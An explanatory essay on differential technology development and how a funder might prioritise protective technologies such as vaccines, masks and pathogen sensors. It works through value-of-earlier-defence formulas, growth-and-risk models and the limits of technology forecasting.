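# How to choose which defensive technologies to prioritise under differential technology development

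## What is differential technology development, and what has to be chosen?

Differential technology development is a strategy for lowering risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. People who follow it speed up protective technologies and, where they can, slow down dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002. Interest has since centred on synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, and some funders now cite the strategy as a reason for their grants.

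Suppose a foundation is worried about an engineered pandemic and has proposals for a broad vaccine, an antiviral drug, better protective masks, a sensor that detects pathogens, and software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Each would plausibly lower the danger, but the foundation only has enough money to fund one properly or two badly. The rule "protection before danger" gives it a reason to fund something on the list but barely helps it decide which.

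How to choose is still an open research problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, lists unanswered questions that include which domains most need defensive technology and which interventions matter most in those domains.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects, Bostrom (2002) argued that no ban will be fully effective against a technology that promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order, so he proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation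 of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biotechnology he listed vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, which is roughly the foundation's list, but did not rank them.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom restated the idea as a formal principle, which the university handout *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reproduces. The new wording emphasises existential risk and includes protection against natural hazards. It also replaces the 2002 paper's "implementation" of technologies with "development". "Implementation" was arguably the better word, because a mask design protects people only once masks are made and worn.

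The strategy relies on a broader claim, the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom put forward in 2009. Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development* explains it as the claim that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* (2023) gives a more sweeping version, which covers every capability that the laws of physics allow. Sandberg points out that such a claim is strictly false, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts while time and matter are finite, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He thinks this objection is uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation can get a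 significant capability once somebody, possibly a single person, wants it.

Sandberg's examples include Leonardo da Vinci's idea of flight by airscrew, which helicopters achieved a few centuries later, and Charles Babbage's programmable mechanical calculator, which he envisioned in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. Sandberg picked these from the successes, so they illustrate the conjecture without testing it. They are better evidence about timing, since Sandberg adds that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. If that is right, the machine came more than 150 years later than it might have. A technology can be close to inevitable in the long run even though its arrival date could vary widely, and differential technology development tries to change that date.

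The conjecture applies to protective technologies as much as to dangerous ones. If somebody will eventually invent the broad vaccine anyway, the foundation's grant makes the vaccine available sooner. Its effect is the time between the date when people start using the vaccine with the grant and the date when they would have started without it (the *years brought forward*). But the conjecture gives no timetable, so it is a poor guide for anyone worried about the next ten years in particular. It is also about which capabilities will be developed, not whether they will be used, so it doesn't imply that hospitals will ever stockpile the masks. A project that gets a known defence onto shelves may therefore achieve something that would otherwise never have happened.

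### The definition and the four classes

Bostrom's wording covers beneficial technologies of every kind. Twenty years later, the preprint *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) defined the term more narrowly as "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing".

Differential technology development has two conditions. First, one technology has to change the risk that comes from another. A cure for baldness fails this test. Second, somebody has to change when one arrives relative to the other. A project that brings a weapon and its antidote forward by five years each doesn't change their relative timing. As an example of a different order, Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come later, and argues that if they had come first,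 they would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World.

Differential technology development can be useful even if technologies don't arrive in the ideal order. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that it can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Car safety is an example, because cars spread slowly enough for people to observe the harm and design against it.

The same five authors have grown more modest about what the definition can do. In 2022 Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a "responsible innovation principle", but their December 2023 revision of the preprint presented it as "one lens" that helps to generate options, which decision-makers should then weigh more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), published in *Science and Public Policy*, also changed the name, though "differential technological development" is still among the keywords.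 The modest reading is the right one for a funder, because the definition identifies projects that bear on one specific risk but doesn't cover what they cost, what else they do, or who bears the side effects. The foundation can use it to put the vaccine and the masks on its list, but needs other criteria to choose between them.

*Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, the forum post that announced the preprint, sets out four classes of technology. *Risk-increasing technologies*, such as nuclear weapons and fossil-fuel power plants, do harm gradually or create the potential for a catastrophe. The other three classes are protective, each in a different way.

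A *defensive technology* lowers the risk from another technology without modifying it. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, which makes a crash less deadly without changing the car's basic technology. The distinction is slightly blurry here because the belt is attached to the car. A vaccine is a clearer example, since it does not alter the weapon that spreads the pathogen. A *safety technology* modifies the dangerous technology itself. Permissive action links, coded locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make it harder for an unauthorised person to use one. A *substitute technology* gives the same benefit at less risk. Solar power, for example, provides electricity without the emissions of a coal plant.

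The distinction between these classes matters because each depends on different people's cooperation. A safety technology is built into the dangerous thing, so whoever makes or owns that thing has to accept it. For example, the locks were mandatory, but military resentment delayed their installation for many years, and Sandberg cites a claim that the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. A defensive technology needs the cooperation of the people at risk, who usually have more reason to give it. A substitute has to win over the customers of the product it replaces, most of whom will look at the price first.

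In the same post, the authors saw merit in defining "technology" more broadly, to include methods and the design of institutions as well as gadgets. The broader definition is probably better for setting priorities, because a procedure for distributing masks in the first week of an outbreak competes for the same money as a better mask and could easily be worth more.

### One technology, several classes

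A technology's class depends on which risk is being considered, and sometimes on which people. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the preprint, gives the example of a large, heavy car, which protects the people inside but shifts the risk onto people in smaller cars.

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) collects harder cases. A shield against long-range missiles is defensive if the named risk is a missile attack on the country that owns it. If the named risk is nuclear war, many analysts have argued that the shield adds to the risk, because a country that fears retaliation less may be more willing to strike first. Vaccines protect against epidemics, but an aggressor that has vaccinated its own side can release a disease more safely. Some people see geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) as a defence against global warming,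 but Bostrom (2019) used it as an example of what not to develop, at least in forms that would let a single actor alter the climate drastically.

In his original paper, Bostrom included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies he wanted early. He argued that it should come before advanced nanotechnology. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever happens. If superintelligence comes first, it can speed up the work on defences and so shorten the period in which people can build destructive nanomachines and nobody can stop them. If nanotechnology comes first, it does little to make superintelligence safer.

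This argument rests on how each technology would change the risk from the other. That is a good way to compare any two orders of development, but the premises here are questionable. Nielsen objects that a superintelligence might help the builders of nanoweapons more than the defenders, in which case having it early would make matters worse. He also suspects that what people count as protective depends a good deal on fashion. Around 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. By 2024 the reverse was true, and he doubted that many would still call work on superintelligence protective.

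Nielsen then asks whether the category is defined well enough to be useful. He grants that it works for familiar technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials or safer aircraft, but finds it shaky for the long-run effects of new ones, where people most want to use it. He reaches no firm conclusion beyond caution and regular, independent re-evaluation. Asking about a specific risk over a specific period, rather than whether a technology is protective in general, solves part of this problem. For example, evidence can help answer whether a particular sensor lowers the chance that an engineered virus spreads undetected in the next fifteen years. But somebody still has to add up a technology's effects on different risks, and well-informed people will add them up differently.

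### Who chooses, and with what

Sandbrink and colleagues consider four groups that choose which technologies to prioritise. Governments set priorities for research funding, regulators write the rules for technologies, philanthropists fund research and development, and companies can make such choices part of their social responsibility policy. Founders and individual researchers also make these choices when they decide what to work on.

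Some classes of technology are easier to influence than others. A grant can start work on a defensive technology without anyone's permission, but slowing a dangerous technology or building safety into it usually takes more than a grant. The preprint, in a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, warns that both may be difficult unless a single actor or a few coordinating ones lead the field. It suggests that international organisations may have the most leverage over technologies with consequences for global power. Academic research follows funding readily ("perhaps too readily", Sandberg remarks), but he cautions that grants cannot bring everything about. He adds that competition or a shared vision can sometimes motivate people too, though rarely strongly enough on its own.

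A good protective project is more likely to be funded when many funders judge it independently. Sandberg draws here on the unilateralist's curse, an argument about actions that take only one person to carry out. If fifty well-meaning laboratories each decide independently whether to release something harmful, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. By the same calculation, if each of fifty funders has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing a protective project's merit, the chance that at least one funds it is also about 92 per cent.

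Real funders are less independent than this, since they read the same reports and watch one another. The blessing also holds only if the project does protect, because a harmful project that looks protective also needs only one enthusiastic funder. The calculation also implies that the foundation's own grant may add less than it seems to. If another funder would have paid for the vaccine next year, the grant brings it forward by one year at most. Sandberg observes that a technology being unglamorous is often a good sign.

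### What a choice has to settle

Sandberg concludes that the strategy has a fair chance when people can judge the technology's effects, which is easier if these are direct, and when effort, particularly research policy, can speed up its development. The technology should also reduce the target risk, ideally by a short causal route, and spread easily to the places that need it. It should be possible to make the technology itself safe. A funder with five eligible proposals needs to ask how well each one meets these conditions.

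One such question is how much it helps to have a technology earlier. Having a sensor two years earlier helps a lot if the danger is high during those two years, and very little if it is not. Another question is whether the technology still protects once attackers have had time to respond. How much protection is enough depends on the goal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that defensive technology is unlikely to make widely available, lightly governed AI safe, because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. A single grant can be worth making for much less protection than that, and the paper acknowledges that defences may avert some of the risks.

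The foundation also has to ask whether its effort can speed up the technology, and whether anyone will use the result. These four factors multiply, so weakness on any one of them undermines strength on the others. A nearly perfect lock with a code of all zeros protects about as well as no lock, and a grant for a brilliant vaccine achieves nothing if the vaccine would have arrived in the same month without it.

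Choosing technologies also requires choosing whose values to judge them by. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it makes necessary rules easier to enforce. Nielsen expects that surveillance will by default increase risk, and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Their disagreement is partly about facts and partly about how much freedom to give up for how much safety. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin gives one answer to the second question in the full name of his programme, d/acc, which stands for "decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration". A foundation that funds sensors before masks also takes a position on that question, even if it doesn't mean to.

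## How much is it worth to have a defence earlier?

An earlier defence prevents whatever harm would have happened in the years gained. To estimate that harm, a funder has to know whether the danger continues through those years or comes from a single event. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies it to AI. A *state risk*, such as the risk of nuclear war, comes from living in a vulnerable condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A *step risk* comes from a one-time event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

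### A danger that lasts

Suppose engineered pandemics are a state risk with an *annual hazard* h, meaning the probability per year that a catastrophe happens. A defence in full use removes a fraction e of that hazard, and a grant brings it into use Δ years earlier. In each year gained, the chance of catastrophe falls from h to h × (1 − e), which is a drop of h × e. Over all the years gained, the grant avoids a probability of about

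h × e × Δ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard is 1% a year and a defence that removes 40% of it arrives two years earlier. Multiplying these gives a reduction in the chance of catastrophe of about 0.01 × 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 percentage points. The exact figure is 0.79, because the chance of a catastrophe in those two years falls from 1.99% to 1.20%. This approximation gets worse as the hazard grows. For the same defence, with a hazard of 20% a year and five years gained, it gives 40 percentage points when the true figure is 20, because the later years only matter if people get through the earlier ones.

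The formula assumes that the hazard stays the same through the years gained, and that attackers don't respond to the defence by switching to something it doesn't stop. It also assumes that the fraction e describes the defence as people actually use it, accounting for everyone who never gets a mask, and that the grant changes nothing after the date when the defence would have arrived anyway.

The value of a grant also depends on which years it gains, since only years in which the danger exists count. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy estimated when engineered pandemics would become more dangerous. He used forecasts from a tournament in which skilled generalist forecasters ("superforecasters") and specialists debated long-run risks, and inferred that a more dangerous period would begin around 2037 or 2038. The yearly chance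 that an engineered pandemic kills any given person then doubles from about 0.002% to 0.0041% on the superforecasters' figures, and rises sixfold from 0.0075% to 0.0460% on the specialists'. If these figures are roughly right, moving a vaccine from 2042 to 2040 is worth between two and six times as much as moving it from 2034 to 2032.

The absolute value of an earlier defence is also uncertain, because these forecasts differ so much. If a defence that removes 40% of the later hazard worldwide arrived two years earlier, it would save about 260,000 lives in expectation on the superforecasters' figures and about 3 million on the specialists', assuming a population of 8 billion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. But there were only 14 biosecurity specialists, he had to make many assumptions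 to extract annual rates, and the forecasts predate his first draft of 2023. He also expects advances in AI to lower some of the barriers to making bioweapons, so a funder today would want a newer estimate.

Some choices don't require an estimate of the hazard, h. If the vaccine and the masks protect against the same danger in the same years, h multiplies both values and cancels, so the comparison depends only on e × Δ. A funder needs h to compare defences against different dangers, or to decide whether a defence is worth the money.

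### A defence that would have been ready anyway

In the formula, a vaccine that would have arrived just as soon without the grant has a Δ of zero. But a grant can also make a vaccine arrive earlier and still achieve nothing. Suppose the danger begins in year 10 and the vaccine would have been ready in year 6 without the grant. A grant that makes it ready in year 4 gains two years, but the danger hasn't begun in either of them.

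Nobody knows when the danger will begin, so the funder has to weight each year gained by the probability that the danger is present that year. Suppose the danger is equally likely to begin at any time in the next 20 years and then persists. Moving a defence from year 10 to year 8 gains two years, and the danger is present for 0.9 of them on average. With the same hazard and defence as before, that is worth 0.36 percentage points. Moving the defence from year 4 to year 2 also gains two years, but the danger is present for only 0.3 of them on average, so the value is 0.12 points.

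At the other extreme, if a project deploys something nobody else would ever deploy, its Δ is as long as the danger lasts. If only this foundation would ever stockpile the masks and the danger lasts 20 years, the formula gives 8 percentage points and the exact calculation gives 6.9. Such a project can therefore beat a research project that speeds up an invention by two years, even if the masks are less effective than the invention.

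### A danger that comes once

For a step risk, let q be the probability that the event ends in catastrophe if nobody has the defence. The date of the event is uncertain. If the event comes before the defence is ready even with the grant, the grant makes no difference. It also makes no difference if the event comes after the defence would have been ready anyway. The grant only helps if the event falls in the window between those two dates, and then it lowers the risk by q × e. Its value is therefore

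q × e × (the probability that the event falls in the window).

Suppose q is 10%, the defence again removes 40% of the risk, and the event is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years. It has a 10% chance of falling in a given two-year window, so the grant is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.4 percentage points.

A defence that arrives a month after a step risk occurs is useless against it, whereas one that arrives a month late against a lasting danger loses only that month's protection. A funder facing a step risk should therefore care a great deal about when it is likely to occur. If most of the probability lies in the next five years, a grant that brings even a brilliant defence forward from year 12 to year 9 is worth very little.

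Some protection against step risks builds up gradually and has no single date of arrival. McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point, though he calls these estimates very uncertain. If the decline is that steady, a project that puts the whole field six months ahead would lower the risk by about half a percentage point whenever the AI arrives, unless the problem is already solved by then. For this kind of work, knowing the rate of progress matters more to a funder than knowing when the AI will arrive.

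### Subtracting what the project does for the danger

A project can also speed up the thing it is meant to guard against. Research on how a virus evades immunity may help somebody design a worse virus, for example. This *spillover* has a cost that the same arithmetic can capture. If the project makes the danger begin δ years sooner, and nobody has the defence in those extra years, it adds a probability of about h × δ. The net value is then

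h × (e × Δ − δ).

The vaccine that removes 40% of the hazard and arrives two years early stops being worthwhile once it brings the danger forward by 0.8 years. The less effective the defence, the less spillover it takes to cancel out the benefit, because the defence removes only part of the hazard during the years it gains, while the spillover adds the full hazard for as long as the danger is brought forward.

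The size of δ depends on whether the danger still requires new discoveries. Clancy considers the possibility that the published literature already contains the knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic, and that better AI will eventually let people use it. More biology research would then not hasten the danger, so δ would be zero. He puts the chance of this at about 50%, assuming the specialists are right about how large the danger is. A project might still make an existing danger worse by giving attackers useful information, and the funder would have to subtract that increase in the hazard for every year it lasts.

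The subtraction also assumes that the project doesn't change when the danger ends. If it brings that date forward too, there is less to subtract, or nothing. This possibility matters little for a single vaccine but a lot for science as a whole.

### Would faster science do as well?

General research also produces vaccines and sensors, so a foundation might fund faster science in general instead of choosing between them. Clancy's report is mainly about whether that would be good. He compares the benefits of an extra year's worth of science with the harm of entering the dangerous period a year sooner.

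Clancy first considers a parent who can delay the danger by a year for a child and grandchild by pausing science. Let U be the value of a life, and let d be the extra yearly chance of dying once the danger begins. A year of science exposes both the child and the grandchild's future existence to that chance, for an expected loss of 2dU. Only the grandchild benefits, because the benefits of science arrive slowly. Clancy estimates that they raise the value of the grandchild's life by 0.125% through income and by 0.261% through health. The benefits equal the expected loss when d is about 0.2% a year. In his preferred full model, the break-even value is about 0.13%, still well above the added risk he derives from the superforecasters' forecasts (0.0021%) or the specialists' (0.0385%).

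The result changes if a pandemic could end civilisation. Faster science then does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare using the specialists' figures, or roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years using the superforecasters' figures.

Either way, the case for faster science is that it makes people richer and healthier, and it does badly as protection. Clancy assumes that a year of better science would cut the yearly hazard by a relative 0.26% or so, the same proportion by which he thinks it cuts ordinary mortality. In his model, each year brings a 2% chance that the world changes beyond recognition, so the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average. The cut therefore saves the equivalent of 0.13 years of danger, but the faster science adds a whole year. By comparison, the invented vaccine project saves 0.8 years of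 danger before accounting for spillover. Clancy says 0.26% is arguably a lower bound, since scientists turn quickly to a crisis once it comes, but the cut would have to be about eight times larger to break even on extinction risk.

Clancy thinks there is only about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, though he is cautious about how precise that figure is. He recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals with separate projects, so a foundation whose goal is protection still has to choose between the masks and the vaccine.

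### Do defenders gain more from faster growth?

In an appendix, Clancy gives a reason to think that permanently faster science would help defenders more than attackers. New capabilities are expensive at first, so governments and large companies can use them before small groups can. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so the groups that do are usually small and struggle to recruit experts. If this is right, defenders generally have newer tools than attackers.

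To make this precise, he supposes that the stock of capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. Large organisations can use the whole stock, A, at once. Small groups have to wait T years, so their stock is a = A/(1 + g)ᵀ. A share s of capabilities is useful for defence and a share o for attack. If only small groups attack, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

sA/(oa) = (s/o) × (1 + g)ᵀ.

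The ratio rises with g, because the faster the stock grows, the more a delay of T years leaves small groups without.

Clancy then supposes that AI gives small groups a share x of the gap between the two stocks, so that they have a + x(A − a). Dividing by A gives a ratio of

(s/o) ÷ [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)ᵀ].

When x is zero, this is the same as the first formula. When x is one, the lead disappears and growth has no effect on the ratio. The table gives the ratio for a 20-year lead, assuming defence and attack have equal shares of new capabilities.

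| Share of the gap that AI closes (x) | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without AI, raising growth from 2% to 3% improves the ratio by about a fifth. If AI closes half the gap, the same increase improves it by less than a tenth, and no growth rate can push the ratio above 2. So the argument for faster science is weakest in the situation that worries people most, where AI gives amateurs the abilities of a well-equipped laboratory.

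The length of the lead matters as much as growth. At 2% growth, a lead of 30 years gives a ratio of 1.81, the same as raising growth to 3%. The lead may be much shorter, though. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for "perhaps half a decade". With a five-year lead and 2% growth, the ratio is only 1.10. Giving defenders a capability before potential attackers (*differential access*) lengthens the lead directly, and a funder can try that in one field without speeding up all of science. A single burst of extra science, by contrast, would improve the ratio only for the T years of the lead, until small groups caught up.

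The most doubtful assumption is that large organisations are the defenders. Clancy points out that only states have ever built nuclear weapons, and that building the atomic bomb employed about one in a thousand American workers at its peak. This is good evidence that large organisations get powerful technology first, but poor evidence that they use it only for defence, because they built a weapon. If the attacker is another large organisation, both sides have the whole stock and the ratio is s/o at any growth rate. If a large state attacks people who have only the older tools, the ratio inverts. With a 20-year lead it is 0.67 at 2% growth and 0.55 at 3%, so faster science makes the weaker side less safe.

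Even against small groups, counting capabilities is a rough measure of safety, because an attacker needs only one pathogen that nobody can defend against. A defence also doesn't protect everyone as soon as a large organisation has it. Elsewhere in the report, Clancy estimates that new technology takes about 54 years to spread from the leading countries to the average person in the world, whereas a pandemic crosses borders in weeks. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, and he cites the rapid rollout of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. But that speed depended on large organisations choosing to act, and the growth rate does not guarantee that they will.

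### Growing out of danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more ambitious argument for speeding everything up. It starts with a model in which the hazard depends only on the overall level of technology. Cumulative risk, X, is the area under the hazard curve over time, and the probability of surviving for good is e^(−X). Civilisation has to pass through every level of technology, so moving faster means spending less time at each one, which reduces X.

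Suppose the world must pass through three levels before it becomes safe. Each level lasts ten years, and the hazards are 0.1%, 1% and 0.1% a year, in that order. Cumulative risk is 0.12 and the chance of survival is about 89%. If progress doubles in speed, each level lasts five years, cumulative risk falls to 0.06 and survival rises to about 94%. But the first decade is more dangerous in the faster world, because people reach the middle level after five years instead of ten. In conference slides on the same model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

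All this depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary acceleration cannot change that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted that a safe future is coming without defending the claim well. They argue for it on the grounds that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In their second model, new technology always raises the hazard directly, but a planner can lower it by giving up some consumption. They assume that restraint lowers the hazard by a higher power than technology raises it. A society that kept its consumption constant while its technology improved would then grow safer, and one that valued its future enough could become safer while still growing richer. The hazard would rise at first and later fall.

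Real governments may not behave like that planner. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that even rich countries can spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and growth, adds that people might lock in the values of a transformative AI before they notice the danger, so spending on safety comes too late. Both objections are serious because wealth only helps if someone is able and willing to spend it on protection.

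Step risks, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risks, weaken the case further. In their model, the hazard from these risks depends on how fast new technology arrives. If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, doing the experiments twice as fast doubles the yearly hazard but halves its duration, so the total risk stays the same. If experiments are riskier when more of them happen at once, going faster can raise the total. In the abstract of a new version a year later, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a passage from this version which adds that transition risk can limit that rate, so the fastest possible growth is not necessarily the safest.

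The result matters less for the foundation's choice than it first seems, because it applies to an acceleration that speeds up every technology and safeguard together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace. They also construct a case in which faster technology is disastrous. The hazard is the product of a danger that grows with technology and a safeguard factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² after t years, regardless of how fast technology advances. If the danger grows as √(1 + t), cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If faster technology makes the danger grow as (1 + t)¹·⁵, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

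In the same example, if the danger still grows as √(1 + t) but safeguards improve faster, so that their factor shrinks as 1/(1 + t)³, cumulative risk falls from 2 to two-thirds. The chance of survival rises from about 14% to about 51%. The numbers are arbitrary, but the gain comes entirely from the safeguards, because the dangerous technology advances as quickly as before.

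## Can anyone tell in advance whether a technology will reduce risk?

The calculation of an earlier defence's value assumes that the technology lowers the hazard. If it raises the hazard, each year sooner it arrives does harm. So a funder has to judge correctly whether the technology will raise or lower the hazard before an estimate of the size of the effect is useful. The funder usually has to make this judgement before anyone has used the technology.

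### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described the main difficulty in 1980. Early on, people can still change how a technology develops, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that by then many people have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

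Nielsen counts the switch from ammonia to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators as a case of the market reducing a risk, because CFCs are neither toxic nor flammable. But as Brink News explains, they were also stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where they damaged the ozone layer. Someone who considered only the dangers of ammonia would have correctly judged CFCs safer in that respect, but missed the much larger risk to the ozone layer.

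The dilemma is less severe for protective technologies, because people can often add a defence late without having to overcome opposition from everyone who depends on the dangerous technology. People also know something about a technology's risks early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine may be hard to understand, but it burns fuels and emits gases that regulators have dealt with before.

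According to the same article, prediction and control are harder when the harm works through a newly discovered mechanism, when it depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad capability with no definite use. The article also notes that regulation has usually lagged behind technology. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone reduced their emissions. Late regulation only works if the damage builds up gradually, and the damage from an engineered pandemic might not.

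### When prediction is easier

Sandberg describes two failures to foresee a technology's effects. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether his gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that don't reflect radar. He was advised that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the US stealth bomber.

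Maxim knew what his gun did but misjudged how people would respond to it, whereas the censors missed a direct military use. But Maxim's kind of argument isn't always foolish. Nielsen gives the example of a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which lets it devastate another country but is meant to deter everyone from using nuclear weapons. Whether it makes people safer depends on factors outside the missiles themselves, such as military doctrine and relations between countries.

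Sandberg still thinks prediction is possible in some cases. For example, it is fairly obvious that solar power is roughly good and that a new long-lived poison is roughly bad. He suggests that prediction is generally easier if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **The risk comes from a defining feature.** Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so people could foresee that nuclear bombs would be more destructive long before they built one. Research that makes a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible has an equally foreseeable danger.
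- **The technology improves incrementally.** Large language models do better what earlier language software did badly, so it was foreseeable that they would enable new scams and disinformation. Smooth trends also help with timing. The cost of reading DNA has fallen exponentially, and Sandberg infers that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible.
- **The technology spreads slowly or under control.** People can then observe its effects and respond, as they did with cars.

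Most of these examples are predictions of harm. Predicting that a vaccine will make the world safer is harder, because the vaccine has to work, reach people, and not provoke a response that cancels the benefit. The condition about slow spread is also of limited use against catastrophes. Engineers learned about car safety from many separate crashes, but learning about pandemic defences that way would mean suffering many pandemics.

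General-purpose technologies, such as the internet, meet these conditions poorly. The internet's defining feature, moving data, isn't tied to any particular harm or benefit. Most of its effects depend on what people build with it, and a new use can appear suddenly even if connections get faster at a steady rate. Sandberg describes such technologies as unpredictable, often with a complex mix of good and bad effects. A narrow prediction about one use can still succeed, as the prediction about scams shows, so a funder should ask about a particular application of AI before asking about AI in general.

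Sandberg borrows from earlier work on technological fixes the rule that a protective technology should have results people can agree on, as well as a short causal route to the problem. A mask does well on both counts because it stops particles that people would otherwise breathe in, and a laboratory can count how many get through. Sandbrink and colleagues are also cautious about prediction, calling it "sometimes viable" in the journal version of their paper.

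### How accurate have technology forecasts been?

Few people have gone back to check long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reviewed the studies they could find, with these results among others:

| What people forecast | Years ahead | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|
| The date of a technological event | Up to 10 | 38–39% |
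| The date of a technological event | 11 or more | 14% |
| Whether 18 developments in mental health care would happen | 30 | 72% (13 of 18) |
| Computing and communication in the year 2000 | 33 | About 80% |
| Other technologies in the year 2000 | 33 | Less than about 50% |

The studies used different tests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. A forecast of a date counted as successful if it was off by no more than 30% of the time predicted, so a 10-year forecast could be off by three years and a 20-year forecast by six. Long-range forecasts did much worse even though this rule allowed them larger errors.

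The mental health forecasters only had to say whether something would happen. Coin tosses for the 18 developments would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters' score is decent but not overwhelming evidence of skill. Another study in the review had more encouraging results on dates. Forecasts made 10 years ahead of when a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries were typically off by one to three years, though the study apparently relied on expert opinion to check them.

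Kott and Perconti then ran their own test of 81 predictions about military technology in 2020. The predictions came from five sources published between 1990 and 2000, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists and technologists scored their accuracy, which Kott and Perconti judged to be quite high overall.

The test was generous, because a prediction counted as entirely true if a fully tested prototype existed anywhere in the technologically developed world, even if no army used it. Kott and Perconti also excluded predictions that were too vague to check, and removed caveats such as "if research goes well" from the rest. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which matter most to a foundation worried about pandemics. They could not measure what the forecasters failed to think of, because they scored only the predictions that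 had been made.

These studies tested whether people could predict if and when a technology would arrive, not whether it would reduce risk, so they bear mainly on estimates of timing. If a funder's case for a vaccine depends on the danger beginning in 2038 rather than 2045, the 14% figure is a reason to distrust that case. To study technologies' effects, Nielsen suggests in-depth historical surveys of which ones had surprising consequences, good or bad. Such a survey would be more useful to a funder than another study of arrival dates.

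### Should funders try to predict at all?

Nielsen has often found that people are sure whether a technology is defensive or offensive, but disagree about which it is. Some say brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they could help people keep up with very capable AI, while others say they are obviously offensive because companies or governments could use them to influence people's thoughts. He has also argued that some research meant to make AI safe has plausibly sped up dangerous AI. These difficulties might lead someone to stop predicting and respond only to problems that are imminent or very well understood, which Nielsen calls a "just-in-time approach".

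Market pressure has worked well in aviation. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. But Nielsen himself explains that manufacturers had a strong reason to fix the problem because passengers bore the risk immediately and visibly. Markets respond much less well to harms that are delayed, widely shared, or borne by people who never bought the product.

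Waiting is also a bad plan for anything that takes years to build. A foundation can wait for an outbreak before it decides where to send masks, but if it also waits to pay for the factory, the masks will come too late. So the just-in-time approach is best for decisions that people can carry out quickly. Tanglao (2024), in *Michael Nielsen*, quotes an essay in which Nielsen still recommends working on differential technology development.

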